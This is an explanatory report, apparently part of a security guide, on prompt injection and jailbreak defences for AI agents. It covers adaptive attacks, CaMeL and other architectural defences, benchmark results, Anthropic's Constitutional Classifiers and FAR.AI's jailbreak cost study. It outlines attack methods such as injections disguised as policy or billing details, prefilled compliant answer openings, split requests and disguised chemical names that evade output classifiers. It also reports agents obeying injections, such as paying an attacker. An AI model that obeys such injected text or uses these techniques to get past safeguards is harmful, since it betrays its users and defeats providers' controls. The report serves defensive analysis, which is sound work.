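Real attackers can change their wording when an attack fails. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, gave twelve published defences that kind of opponent. Ten of the twelve guard against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. The researchers, several of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose for each defence whichever attack they thought most likely to work:

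- Search: a language model proposes variants of an injection, a program scores them against the defended system, and the best ones become the starting point for the next round.
- Reinforcement learning: the researchers train an attacking model, rewarding it when its injections work.
- Gradients: a program uses the target model's weights to calculate which changes to the text would help. The researchers found this unreliable for language models.
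- People: more than 500 participants attacked the defences in an online competition.

Search raised the attack success rate against spotlighting and sandwiching from about 1% to over 95%, and against Meta SecAlign from 2% to 96%. Reinforcement learning attacks defeated StruQ in every case tested. Among the classifiers, PIGuard held up best, letting through 71% of attacks, while three others let through more than 90%. Against MELON, 76% of attacks succeeded even when the attacker knew nothing about it. When the attacker knew its design, the search found injections that had no harmful effect during the summarizing run, and the rate rose to 95%. On a subset of scenarios that both tried, search succeeded in 69%, and the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

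Many of the successful injections did not look like attacks. Some presented the malicious action as company policy, or as a step the agent had to complete before doing what the user wanted. A classifier strict enough to catch such text would also delete a lot of ordinary business writing. Stacking several classifiers did not solve the problem, although Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers useful against unsophisticated attackers.

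These percentages show that the defences can be broken, but they don't measure how often criminals would break them. The attackers had ample computing power, and some saw the classifier's confidence score after each try. But rewording alone can make attacks much more successful. In *CODEL*, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) rewrote 48 AgentDojo attacks by hand so that the malicious goal appeared as part of a plausible workflow, without changing the goal, the position of the text or the tool it targeted. The success rate rose from 6% to 21% against Meta SecAlign, from 15% to 33% against PIGuard, and from 8% to 54% against TSGuard, another defence.

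Yang and colleagues responded with CoDeL, a training method in which a program searches for injections that still work, especially those whose effects appear late. The model trains on its failures, and the search starts again. The training penalizes the model for abandoning the user's task as well as for obeying an injection, so it cannot score well by refusing everything. Average attack success fell from 36.4% to 4.2% across their benchmarks. That is a large improvement, but Meta SecAlign's 2% was also a benchmark figure, and the rate rose when an attacker searched for weaknesses in that particular defence.

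### Limiting what a deceived model can do

The second family of defences starts from the assumption that some injections will succeed. The simplest are fixed permissions, such as the rules described earlier that let the support assistant search only the sender's records and email only the sender's verified address. These work well when the company knows in advance what the assistant needs. A general-purpose agent is harder to restrict because one user may want it to pay a bill and another to reorganize a calendar.

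In Progent, a research system, a language model reads the user's request and drafts rules for that task about which tools the agent may call and with what arguments. Ordinary code then checks every call against the rules. Injected text cannot override this check, but the model can also loosen the rules in response to what the tools return, so an attacker can target that model.

Another defence is to have a person approve the assistant's actions, such as a clerk who reads each email it drafts before it goes out. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) warns that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. Even a careful clerk can miss customer data that an injection has encoded in characters the screen does not display. Approval also takes up some of the time the assistant was supposed to save.

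A more thorough approach separates the part of the system that makes decisions from the part that reads untrusted text. Simon Willison proposed this in 2023 as the dual-LLM pattern. A privileged model plans the work and can use tools, but it never receives untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. When the quarantined model extracts an email address, ordinary software stores it under a name such as `$VAR`. The privileged model can then have the software send an email to `$VAR` without receiving the address itself.

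### CaMeL on a support ticket

In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues developed this idea into CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning). *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the system, describes its main parts: a planning model, a quarantined model, an interpreter that runs the plan, and tags that record where each piece of data came from and who may read it.

Suppose a clerk at the shoe shop asks the assistant to answer a ticket with the status of the customer's order. The planning model sees this request but not the ticket, and writes a short program like this:

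```
ticket = open_ticket()
number = read("Find the order number", ticket.text)
order  = find_order(number)
reply  = read("Draft a reply about this order", ticket.text, order)
send_email(ticket.sender, reply)
```

The interpreter is ordinary software that runs the program line by line. At each `read` line, it sends text to the quarantined model and stores the answer. It also attaches the tags, marking `number` as coming from a stranger's ticket and `order` as readable only by the shop's staff and the customer who placed the order. Because the quarantined model drafts `reply` from both the ticket and the order, `reply` inherits the restrictions on both.

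Before the interpreter sends the email, it runs a policy, a short function written by the support company. The policy receives the tool call, its arguments and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny". Here it allows the email only if the recipient has permission to read everything that went into it.

The ticket might contain a hidden instruction to look up every customer and email out their addresses. The planning model never reads the ticket's text, so the program it writes contains no such search. The quarantined model reads the instruction and may follow it, but it can only return text. If it returned the number of someone else's order, the interpreter would fetch that order, and the draft might contain the other customer's address. The policy would block the email because the attacker is not on the list of people who may read that order.

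As with a parameterised SQL query, the untrusted text only supplies values. But a database only compares those values, while here a model produces them by interpreting the text, so an attacker can influence what they are. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) works through a similar email task. The injected text cannot change the message's subject or body because the plan has already fixed them. The recipient's address comes from the untrusted email, and it stays marked "untrusted" wherever the program uses it.

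The tags are essential. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses a dual-LLM agent without them. In that agent, an injection cannot add a tool call to the plan, but it can make the quarantined model copy private notes into a reply that was already part of the plan.

Like the simple address check, CaMeL can't stop a reply that goes to the right customer but contains false information. This kind of harm is explicitly outside its scope.

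CaMeL also has drawbacks. The company must write policies for its tools, and the planning model must plan every step without access to the ticket. If the customer wants an exchange instead of a status update, the program has no step for handling that. According to CaMeL's developers, an agent built on OpenAI's o3 model and protected by CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The protected agent used nearly three times as much text, which makes it more expensive to run.

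### Six ways to build a safer agent

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues place CaMeL among six design patterns. In all six, once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. The table applies the patterns to the support assistant.

| Pattern | In the support assistant | What an injection can still do | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
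| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Get the wrong item picked | Requests that nobody foresaw fail |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads untrusted text | Change the content of a call, such as the wording of an email | The agent cannot choose its next step from what it finds |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and returns only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified | Suits only jobs that split into independent pieces |
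| Dual LLM | The planner handles the reader's answers by name, without seeing them | Corrupt the reader's answers | The planner cannot react to what the text says |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a whole program, as in CaMeL | Corrupt text that the program passes on | The planner must foresee every step and branch |
| Context minimization | A program removes the customer's message before the model writes its answer | Influence which information the system looks up | The answer cannot draw on the details of the message |

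Following a pattern does not by itself make an agent safe, because tools that look harmless can do damage in combination. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a file assistant that commits in advance to two commands, one that finds files and one that moves them. An injection could still use those commands to find confidential files and move them to a public drive.

The support assistant is harder to protect if it answers tickets without a clerk, because CaMeL derives its plan from a trusted request and here the only request comes from a stranger. The company could combine two of the patterns. A model without tools would sort each ticket into "order status", "return", "address change" or "other", and ordinary code would run a fixed program for each of the first three, using only the sender's own records. Staff would handle the rest. An injection could then select the wrong program,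 but it could not create a new one or reach another customer's data. The assistant would also be much less flexible, since customers could write in their own words but it could handle only three kinds of request.

### Both families in the same test

*The Attacker Moves Second* did not test any of these architectural defences. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) put both families through the same adaptive test. Its attacker is weaker than Nasr's and more like an ordinary criminal. It has no access to the agent's internals, isn't told which defence is running, and receives only the number of times each injection succeeds. In each of six rounds, another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, analyses the results, suggests why attempts failed and writes a new injection.

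Ma and colleagues tested ten defences on five models, using 57 user tasks from AgentDojo. They combined the tasks with attackers' goals to make 389 attack cases. The table gives results for GPT-4o-mini, an older, small OpenAI model that is vulnerable to prompt injection. "Tasks completed" is the share of tasks the agent finished when nobody attacked it.

| Defence | Type | Tasks completed | Success of fixed attack | Success of adaptive attack |
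|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| Protect AI | Classifier | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Model that removes injections | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Progent | Rules for each task | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| DRIFT | Plan plus a model that checks for deviations | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
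| ROPE | Tracks where arguments come from | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | Separate planner, reader and tags | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

PIGuard stopped every fixed attack but let through 28% of the adaptive ones. In one case, the user asked the agent to pay a bill. The fixed attack inserted an obvious message to the AI assistant, which PIGuard removed. The adaptive attack looked like ordinary billing details with a new account number and contained nothing that read as a command, so PIGuard let it through and the agent paid the attacker. When the user has already told the agent to do whatever a document requires, an attacker needs to add little that a filter would recognise as an instruction.

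The defences that restrict actions held up better. The adaptive attack succeeded more often than the fixed one against DRIFT, but not against Progent, ROPE or CaMeL. Ma and colleagues link DRIFT's result to its use of a language model as a judge. Adaptive attacks can have lower success rates than fixed ones because the attacker had to produce a new injection each time, even where the stock one worked better. ROPE's good balance of security and usefulness needs independent confirmation, since four of AutoDojo's six authors also designed ROPE.

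CaMeL lowered GPT-4o-mini's task completion rate by 40 percentage points, far more than the seven points its developers reported with o3. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls CaMeL's effect on task completion comparatively modest and expects it to shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. The evidence from AutoDojo is mixed. The newer GPT-5.4-mini lost only 25 points, but DeepSeek-v4-Flash, which completed the most tasks without a defence, lost 51. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, earlier researchers found that CaMeL blocked every attack but completed no tasks. Progent reduced task completion only slightly on AgentDojo, but on AgentDyn both models that Ma and colleagues tested with it completed fewer than 7% of tasks. It is hard to write rules strict enough to be safe when nobody knows in advance what a task will involve.

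The wording of the user's request also affected the risk. With PIGuard running, adaptive attacks succeeded in 17% of cases when the user specified exactly what to do, and in 54% when the user handed over the whole decision, as in "do everything on my to-do list". The exact figure for the second group is uncertain because it included only 24 attack cases, but other filters showed the same pattern. A support assistant that acts on whatever a ticket asks for is closer to the to-do list example.

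The choice of model mattered more than most of the defences. With no added defence, only 0.3% of fixed attacks and 1.8% of adaptive ones succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model from 2025. Adding the PIGuard filter reduced the adaptive rate to 0.8%, but cut completed tasks from 70% to 47%. For a company already using a resistant model, the loss of completed tasks may outweigh the extra protection from such a filter.

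Attack success rates were also low in a second test of Progent, reported in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran Progent with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings, and repeated the whole study three times. Progent reduced average attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%. The researchers then wrote an injection that disguised the malicious action as a necessary, pre-approved step, to try to get Progent's rule-writing model to permit it. This injection succeeded only 2.6% of the time.

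This is weak evidence that Progent would stop a determined attacker. Narisetty and colleagues tried one handwritten attack template, and its disguise may have made the agent less likely to act on it. In one of the three settings, no attack worked even without a defence. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45% to 27% and needed about 15 times as many model calls. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which builds security products on the same principle, though they state most of these limits themselves.

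### Success rates for frontier models

Since the model matters so much, a buyer might look for the prompt injection results that model developers publish with each release. These results are hard to compare because each developer chooses its own attacker and test environment.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 in August 2026, partly with GPT-Red, a model it had trained to attack other models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks worked on Sol, one of three versions of GPT-5.6. Indirect attacks, through material such as emails, web pages and files, worked 2.94% to 3.77% of the time, depending on the version. These rates are per attempt and don't measure how often a persistent attacker would succeed. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September, as significantly more robust to injection than GPT-5.6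 Sol.

Anthropic's figures account for repeated attempts more explicitly. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on an external injection benchmark run by Gray Swan. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that summarized the card, gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on coding tasks, with 200 attempts per scenario. The rate for Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model, was 2.09%. The 0.41% could be the share of scenarios that the attacker broke within 200 attempts, which would be an excellent result. It could also be the share of individual attempts that worked, in which case an attacker would have a 56% chance of at least one success in 200 attempts, assuming the attempts were independent. Fable 5 is also two versions behind the current Fable 5.2, and a result for coding is weak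 evidence about an assistant that reads email.

PromptArmor, the firm that tracked changes to AI connectors, runs the same test on several developers' models. It sells services for assessing AI risk, so alarming results are good for its business. The test, *FrontierBreach*, adds attacks to realistic professional tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. The attacks are based on ones PromptArmor's researchers have discovered. PromptArmor ran every model at a medium level of reasoning effort. Attacks succeeded least often against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at 2.4%, followed by Gemini 4 Argon at 4.3%, GPT-6 Astra at 7.6% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 10.0%. They succeeded most often against xAI's Grok 4.5, at 91.4%. The margins of error for the best four models are between two and four percentage points, so their exact order is uncertain. The percentages would fit 210 runs per model, in which case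 Carbon's 2.4% represents five successful attacks.

On the same benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol had a rate of 33.3%, about nine times OpenAI's figure for indirect attacks. Both figures could be accurate, since PromptArmor used different tasks and set out to find attacks that work on the latest models. But the gap shows that a developer's figure is a poor guide to the risk in a product with its own tools and data. Safeguards around the model also change the result, as they did for Opus 4.6.

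Newer models resist prompt injection better. On PromptArmor's test, attacks succeeded against GPT-6 Astra less than a quarter as often as against GPT-5.6 Sol. But a success rate of several percent is still high for a product that receives thousands of emails a day and accepts them from anyone.

### Can prompt injection be fixed?

David C warns that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated. The model developer OpenAI, quoted by Narisetty and colleagues, also considers the problem "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". These claims are persuasive when applied to models, because Nasr and colleagues broke every trained defence they tried. Computer vision researchers have worked on a similar problem, images altered to fool classifiers, for more than a decade without finding a complete solution.

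Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that a system can be secure against prompt injection even if the model inside it is not. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, but think that agents with narrower tasks can.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* supports this with computer-checked proofs. In one example, an agent has access to private notes and reads an email from outside. The proof shows that, with CaMeL-style tags, the notes cannot affect anything the attacker sees, whatever the quarantined model writes. This holds however clever the injection is and however many times the attacker tries, which no test of a model's behaviour could establish.

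The guarantee holds only if the attacker sees no more than the proof assumes. If the system blocks a request but shows the attacker its contents, the refusal can leak private information. Showing only the name of the blocked tool is safe. The CaMeL paper reports similar leaks in CaMeL itself. For example, an attacker might cause a program to stop with an error only when a private value meets some condition. Anyone who can tell whether the program finished then learns something about the value.

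A guarantee also depends on tagging text correctly as trusted or untrusted. CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, but the user may paste in a paragraph from a stranger's email. Any injection in that paragraph then reaches the planning model with the user's authority. Some tasks, such as adding a meeting to a calendar whenever an email asks for one, also require untrusted text to determine the action. CaMeL can ask the user to confirm in these cases, but that brings back the problems of human approval.

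If its permissions and tags are correct, the support company can therefore guarantee that no ticket will make the assistant email one customer's address to another. It has to measure the risk of false replies instead, by testing the product with its real tools against attackers who know its defences.

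## Jailbreaks and the cost of breaking a model's safeguards

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the assistant's own user, who has a valid account and wants an answer that the model's provider forbids. In a prompt injection, the person or company that the assistant works for is usually the victim. A jailbreak takes away the provider's control over what people do with its model, even if no customer records leak. The worst harm may fall on someone outside the conversation, such as the target of a cyberattack that the model helped to plan. A jailbreak can also be a step in another attack, for example when researchers use one to make a model output text from its training data.

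### An authorised user who breaks the rules

Online services have always had customers who abuse them. Some use an email marketing service to send scams, or a free trial of rented servers to mine cryptocurrency. The usual controls don't stop this, because the scammer's login is genuine, the account is allowed to send email, and encryption protects all mail in transit, including scams. Providers rely instead on terms of use, sending limits and closing accounts.

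A jailbreak is abuse of the same kind, but permissions help even less. A permission check applies a rule to something a program can name, such as a ticket or a refund button. A model's knowledge of chemistry has no separate place in the weights, so nobody can attach a rule to it. The same weights also help the model explain why certain cleaning products are dangerous to mix. Encryption doesn't help either, because it keeps text from third parties, and the attacker is the intended reader of the model's output.

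Counting messages is less useful for detecting jailbreaks than for detecting spam, because a spammer has to send thousands of emails while a jailbreaker may need only one successful conversation. However, finding wording that works can take many attempts, which the provider may notice.

### Why safety training fails on unusual requests

Developers train a model to refuse by using examples of harmful requests paired with refusals, which makes it likely to refuse any request that resembles them. This training doesn't remove what the model learned earlier from a much larger and more varied body of text, so the model may still be able to interpret and answer a request in an obscure format that its refusal training barely covered. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason why encoding a request, or turning it into an image, can get it past a model's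 safety training.

Whether a model refuses also depends heavily on how its answer begins. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) of FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, tested a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests. When the researchers wrote the opening of the answer themselves, using the same short text every time, it complied with up to 99.4%. A language model continues whatever text it has, so a compliant opening makes further compliance likely. A company that hosts its own model can stop its users from writing the opening, but not someone who has downloaded the weights.

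More capable models are not automatically harder to jailbreak. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Xander Davies reported that scores on capability benchmarks explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. He attributed the improvements he had measured to engineering work on safeguards.

### Filters and account bans

Since refusal training leaves gaps, developers of the strongest models also run classifiers on requests and answers. Checking the answer can catch harm that an innocent-looking request concealed. Some developers monitor the model's hidden reasoning, which may show that the model is about to comply with a harmful request even when its visible answer is encoded.

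Account monitoring is the layer of defense most similar to conventional SaaS security. A provider can look for users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers, investigate them, close their accounts and retrain the classifiers on what they tried. An attacker can return under another name, but opening each new account takes time and perhaps money.

This works less well when the attacker is a customer's customer. If a shopper tries to jailbreak the shoe shop's assistant, the model provider may receive the shopper's requests mixed with every other shopper's, all from the support company's account. The provider can suspend the support company, but that would cut off all its tenants. Banning only the shopper requires the support company to watch for abuse itself or send the provider an identifier for each user.

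### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed tests of its filters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced the first version, named after its "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, the list permits recipes for mustard but forbids recipes for mustard gas. Anthropic used Claude to turn the list into a large set of example requests and answers, then had these translated into other languages and rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks. It used the examples to train one classifier to check requests and another to check answers. It also trained them on harmless requests so that they would not block too much.

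To test prototype classifiers meant to protect Claude from jailbreaks, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded. The prototype refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run, so Anthropic built a lighter version and tested it with 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks. Of these, 4.4% succeeded, compared with 86% when Claude had no classifiers. The lighter version added 23.7% to computing costs and raised refusals of ordinary users' requests by 0.38 percentage points, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

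For a week in February 2025, Anthropic let the public try to get a model guarded by classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants later did, one of them with a jailbreak that Anthropic judged universal. The participants had an advantage over real attackers because an automatic grader showed them at once whether an answer was detailed enough, while someone trying to make a weapon would have to test the instructions in practice. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in a product it could have repaired weaknesses as they appeared.

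### The 2026 version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two ways attackers got past the first version of the classifiers. Some attackers scattered pieces of a forbidden request through a long, harmless text and had the model put them together. Others got the model to disguise its answer, for instance by giving dangerous chemicals innocent names. The output classifier received only the answer, so it could not identify the chemicals.

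Disguises of this kind can make a model's answers worse. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74%, but only 32% under one such attack and 49% under another. Cunningham and colleagues didn't treat this loss of accuracy as protection, because the gap between the two attacks suggested that attackers could find a disguise that reduced accuracy less. Timm and colleagues cite later research in which the loss disappeared as models became more capable.

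The first of Anthropic's three changes was an exchange classifier, which reads the request and the answer together. It checks the answer in batches while the model is still writing, so it can stop a harmful answer partway through. It used about 50% more compute than the first version's two classifiers because a larger model had to read every answer.

The second change, a two-stage cascade, reduced that cost. A small classifier screens all traffic and passes the suspicious part, about 10%, to a more accurate classifier. A false alarm at the first stage leads only to a second check, so Anthropic can make that stage very sensitive without refusing more users.

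In the third change, a probe inside the guarded model replaced the small classifier. As a model produces each token, it computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* is the list of learned weights, *b* is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate classifier.

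A probe has to score an answer before it is finished, but its training labels describe whole exchanges. If an answer starts harmlessly and turns harmful at the end, a simple training method would train the probe to flag the harmless start too. Anthropic's method therefore gives most weight to the points where the probe's harm score is highest. It also averages the score over 16 tokens, so that one odd word doesn't block an answer.

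In the final system, which guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe checked every exchange and sent about 5.5% of them to a separate classifier. The system then combined both scores, weighting the probe's slightly more. The combined score worked better than either score alone because the probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes. An attacker has to find wording that the classifier scores as harmless and that also produces harmless-looking activations in the model.

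| System | Computing cost (first version = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, rebuilt for comparison | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The fortyfold cut in computing that Cunningham and colleagues report is relative to the exchange classifier. The final system uses about 29 times less computing than the first version. Its refusal rate of 0.05%, or one request in 2,000, comes from a month of real traffic ending on January 1, 2026. They compare it with 0.38% for the published first version, but when they rebuilt that version with a less strict threshold, it refused only 0.073%. Most of the improvement in refusals therefore didn't come from the new design. The savings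 in computing came from the new design, more efficient software and newer underlying models.

### What "universal" means in the test

Outside testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system and found no universal jailbreak. A jailbreak counted as universal only if one strategy got answers to all eight test questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The questions all concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so a jailbreak that worked only for writing malware would not have counted.

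The testers found one high-risk jailbreak, after 30 hours. Cunningham and colleagues use that label for an attack that gets the model to answer at least six of the eight questions at the same level of detail. Six of eight is 75%, FAR.AI's threshold for calling a jailbreak universal, though the two organizations grade answers differently, so the attack might not have passed FAR.AI's test. A buyer who compares claims about universal jailbreaks needs to check how each one defines the term.

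The counts in the table are also small. If the final system were no better than the rebuilt first version, testers would find an average of about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts, but they would still have about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The time testers needed is some further evidence of an improvement. They took an average of 27 hours to find each of the four jailbreaks that got the rebuilt first version to answer every question, and 100 hours to find the only one that did so with the exchange classifier.

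Expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty hunters had found none for that system, so their failure to find one for the final system is only weak evidence that such experts could not.

### What FAR.AI's testers paid to break four models

If skilled people can eventually break most safeguards, it matters how much effort they need. FAR.AI estimated the cost of that effort in July 2026. Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from published papers, code repositories and online forums. Some techniques carry the harmful request, for instance as a gap to fill in a fictional technical book. Others disguise the request or add pressure to comply. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The researchers tested 1,000 random combinations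 and another 500 that an experienced tester had put together.

They tested each combination on requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive, and cyber attacks. Within a domain, a combination first had to work on at least four of eight requests, and then on at least half of 24 new ones. They ran only the combinations that passed both tests on the full set of 72 requests, and counted those that succeeded on at least 75% as universal jailbreaks.

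| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000, if one exists |

The cost per jailbreak is what the researchers spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. For Grok 4.5, this was less than $4 per jailbreak, and one combination in 16 succeeded. The true numbers of jailbreaks are probably higher, because when the researchers checked 600 answers by hand, they found that their automatic graders had missed 24% of the successful attacks and counted only 2% of the failures as successes.

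Timm and colleagues also modelled an attacker who needs only one jailbreak but tests it on about 100 requests to make sure it is reliable. Depending on the domain, this attacker would spend $102 to $206 on Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the cost for Gemini is no longer "under $300". The order of the models stays the same. Both sets of figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they exclude the cost of building it.

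The two weak models were stronger in biology, where no universal jailbreak was found for either and the cost model's estimate was above $14,000. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), omits this exception and describes $58 as enough to get harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain.

For the two strong models, the $14,000 figure depends on how much FAR.AI tested. If n random tries all fail, we can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3/n. FAR.AI used this limit to calculate a lower bound on an attacker's expected cost. Ten times as many failed tries would have given a bound about ten times as high for the same models.

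The biggest limitation is that the researchers wrote all the attacks in advance and didn't revise them after a refusal. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, adaptive attackers broke defences that had looked strong against fixed attacks. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, acknowledged in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test is deliberately not the hardest possible. The graders also judged whether answers were specific and relevant, but didn't establish whether the instructions would work. FAR.AI had previously helped Anthropic test versions of its classifiers, which may matter because Anthropic's model came out near the top.

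### Newer results and a minimum standard

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released newer models since July. In November 2026, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from the security firm Gray Swan put the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical weapons. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, the chance was 5.7% on chemical weapons and 6.2% on biological weapons. These rates aren't comparable with FAR.AI's prices, because an attack that works on one question may fail on the next. But the rates and FAR.AI's result for Kimi K3.1 Pro that month both suggest that developers still differ widely in how well their models resist jailbreaks.

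The difference matters because an attacker can choose which model to use. Anthropic's classifiers may keep Claude from helping someone build a weapon, but they do little to protect the public if that person can get similar help from another model for $58. FAR.AI therefore proposes a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Version 1.0 requires that a model have reasonable, up-to-date safeguards and that no known or easily discovered version of the 67 techniques reliably produce usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks.

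Timm and colleagues deliberately set a low standard, which developers can meet with defences that competitors already use and have described publicly. Recommended defences include monitoring a model's reasoning and internal activations, using filters that can decode common encodings, and testing techniques in combination. A model that fails is still vulnerable to cheap, well-known methods, but passing doesn't show that a model is secure, since the standard leaves out adaptive attacks and many kinds of harm. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI products.

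Developers also need to hear about the jailbreaks that others find. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one. For decades, conventional software has had a system for reporting flaws, including a common scale for rating their severity. In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a similar scale for jailbreaks. It grades a jailbreak by how much capability it gives an attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

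### Government testers in Britain

The UK AI Security Institute has tested leading models since November 2023, and measures safeguards by the time its specialists need to break them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, brings together two years of results. Over several generations of models, the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours, according to Computer Weekly.

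Davies reports that his team jailbroke every system it tested, but the time needed for some models rose from about ten minutes to seven hours within six months. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. Models with downloadable weights were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

The difference between five hours and ten minutes matters to an application company. Developers have put most of their effort into preventing misuse for weapons and cyberattacks, and the strong results for Claude and GPT come from those areas. Those results are weak evidence of whether a shopper can get the shoe shop's assistant to write abuse.

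In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. It works by querying the model repeatedly and needs no access to its weights. FAR.AI left this kind of attack out of its leaderboard, partly because of the expense, so the models that held up in July were not tested against it there. The many queries give a provider something to detect, which makes account monitoring more important. In May, a reporter watched four of the institute's specialists try to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. After it refused, they turned to a custom algorithm, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

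### What each kind of company stands to lose

For a model developer, the main danger is that a jailbreak gives someone real help with a weapon or a large cyberattack. Such an event would be rare but could harm many people, and the developer can't take the information back. This justifies using expensive classifiers and wrongly refusing some legitimate requests, such as those from chemistry students. A developer that releases its weights gives up most of the other layers of protection, because users can run the model without filters and the developer has no accounts to ban.

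The support company faces smaller losses that are much more likely. A customer could publish an abusive reply from the assistant, or get it to promise a refund that the shop doesn't offer. Someone could also use it as a general-purpose chatbot, and the company would have to pay the model provider for the tokens.

A Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, had two of these problems in December 2023, after visitors noticed that its sales chatbot ran on ChatGPT. One visitor, Chris Bakke, told it to agree with anything the customer said, and it accepted his offer of one dollar for a new Chevrolet Tahoe. Another had it write computer code. Bakke never got the car, and the dealership's main loss was embarrassment. Because he broke the dealership's rules and not OpenAI's, his attack was strictly a direct prompt injection rather than a jailbreak, but the two are hard for an application company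 to separate.

A company can be liable for what its chatbot tells an honest customer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its chatbot wrongly said that travellers could claim a bereavement discount after their trip. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't responsible for the chatbot's statements. Someone who deliberately manipulates a chatbot into making a ridiculous offer would probably have a much weaker claim, because they could hardly say they had relied on the offer in good faith.

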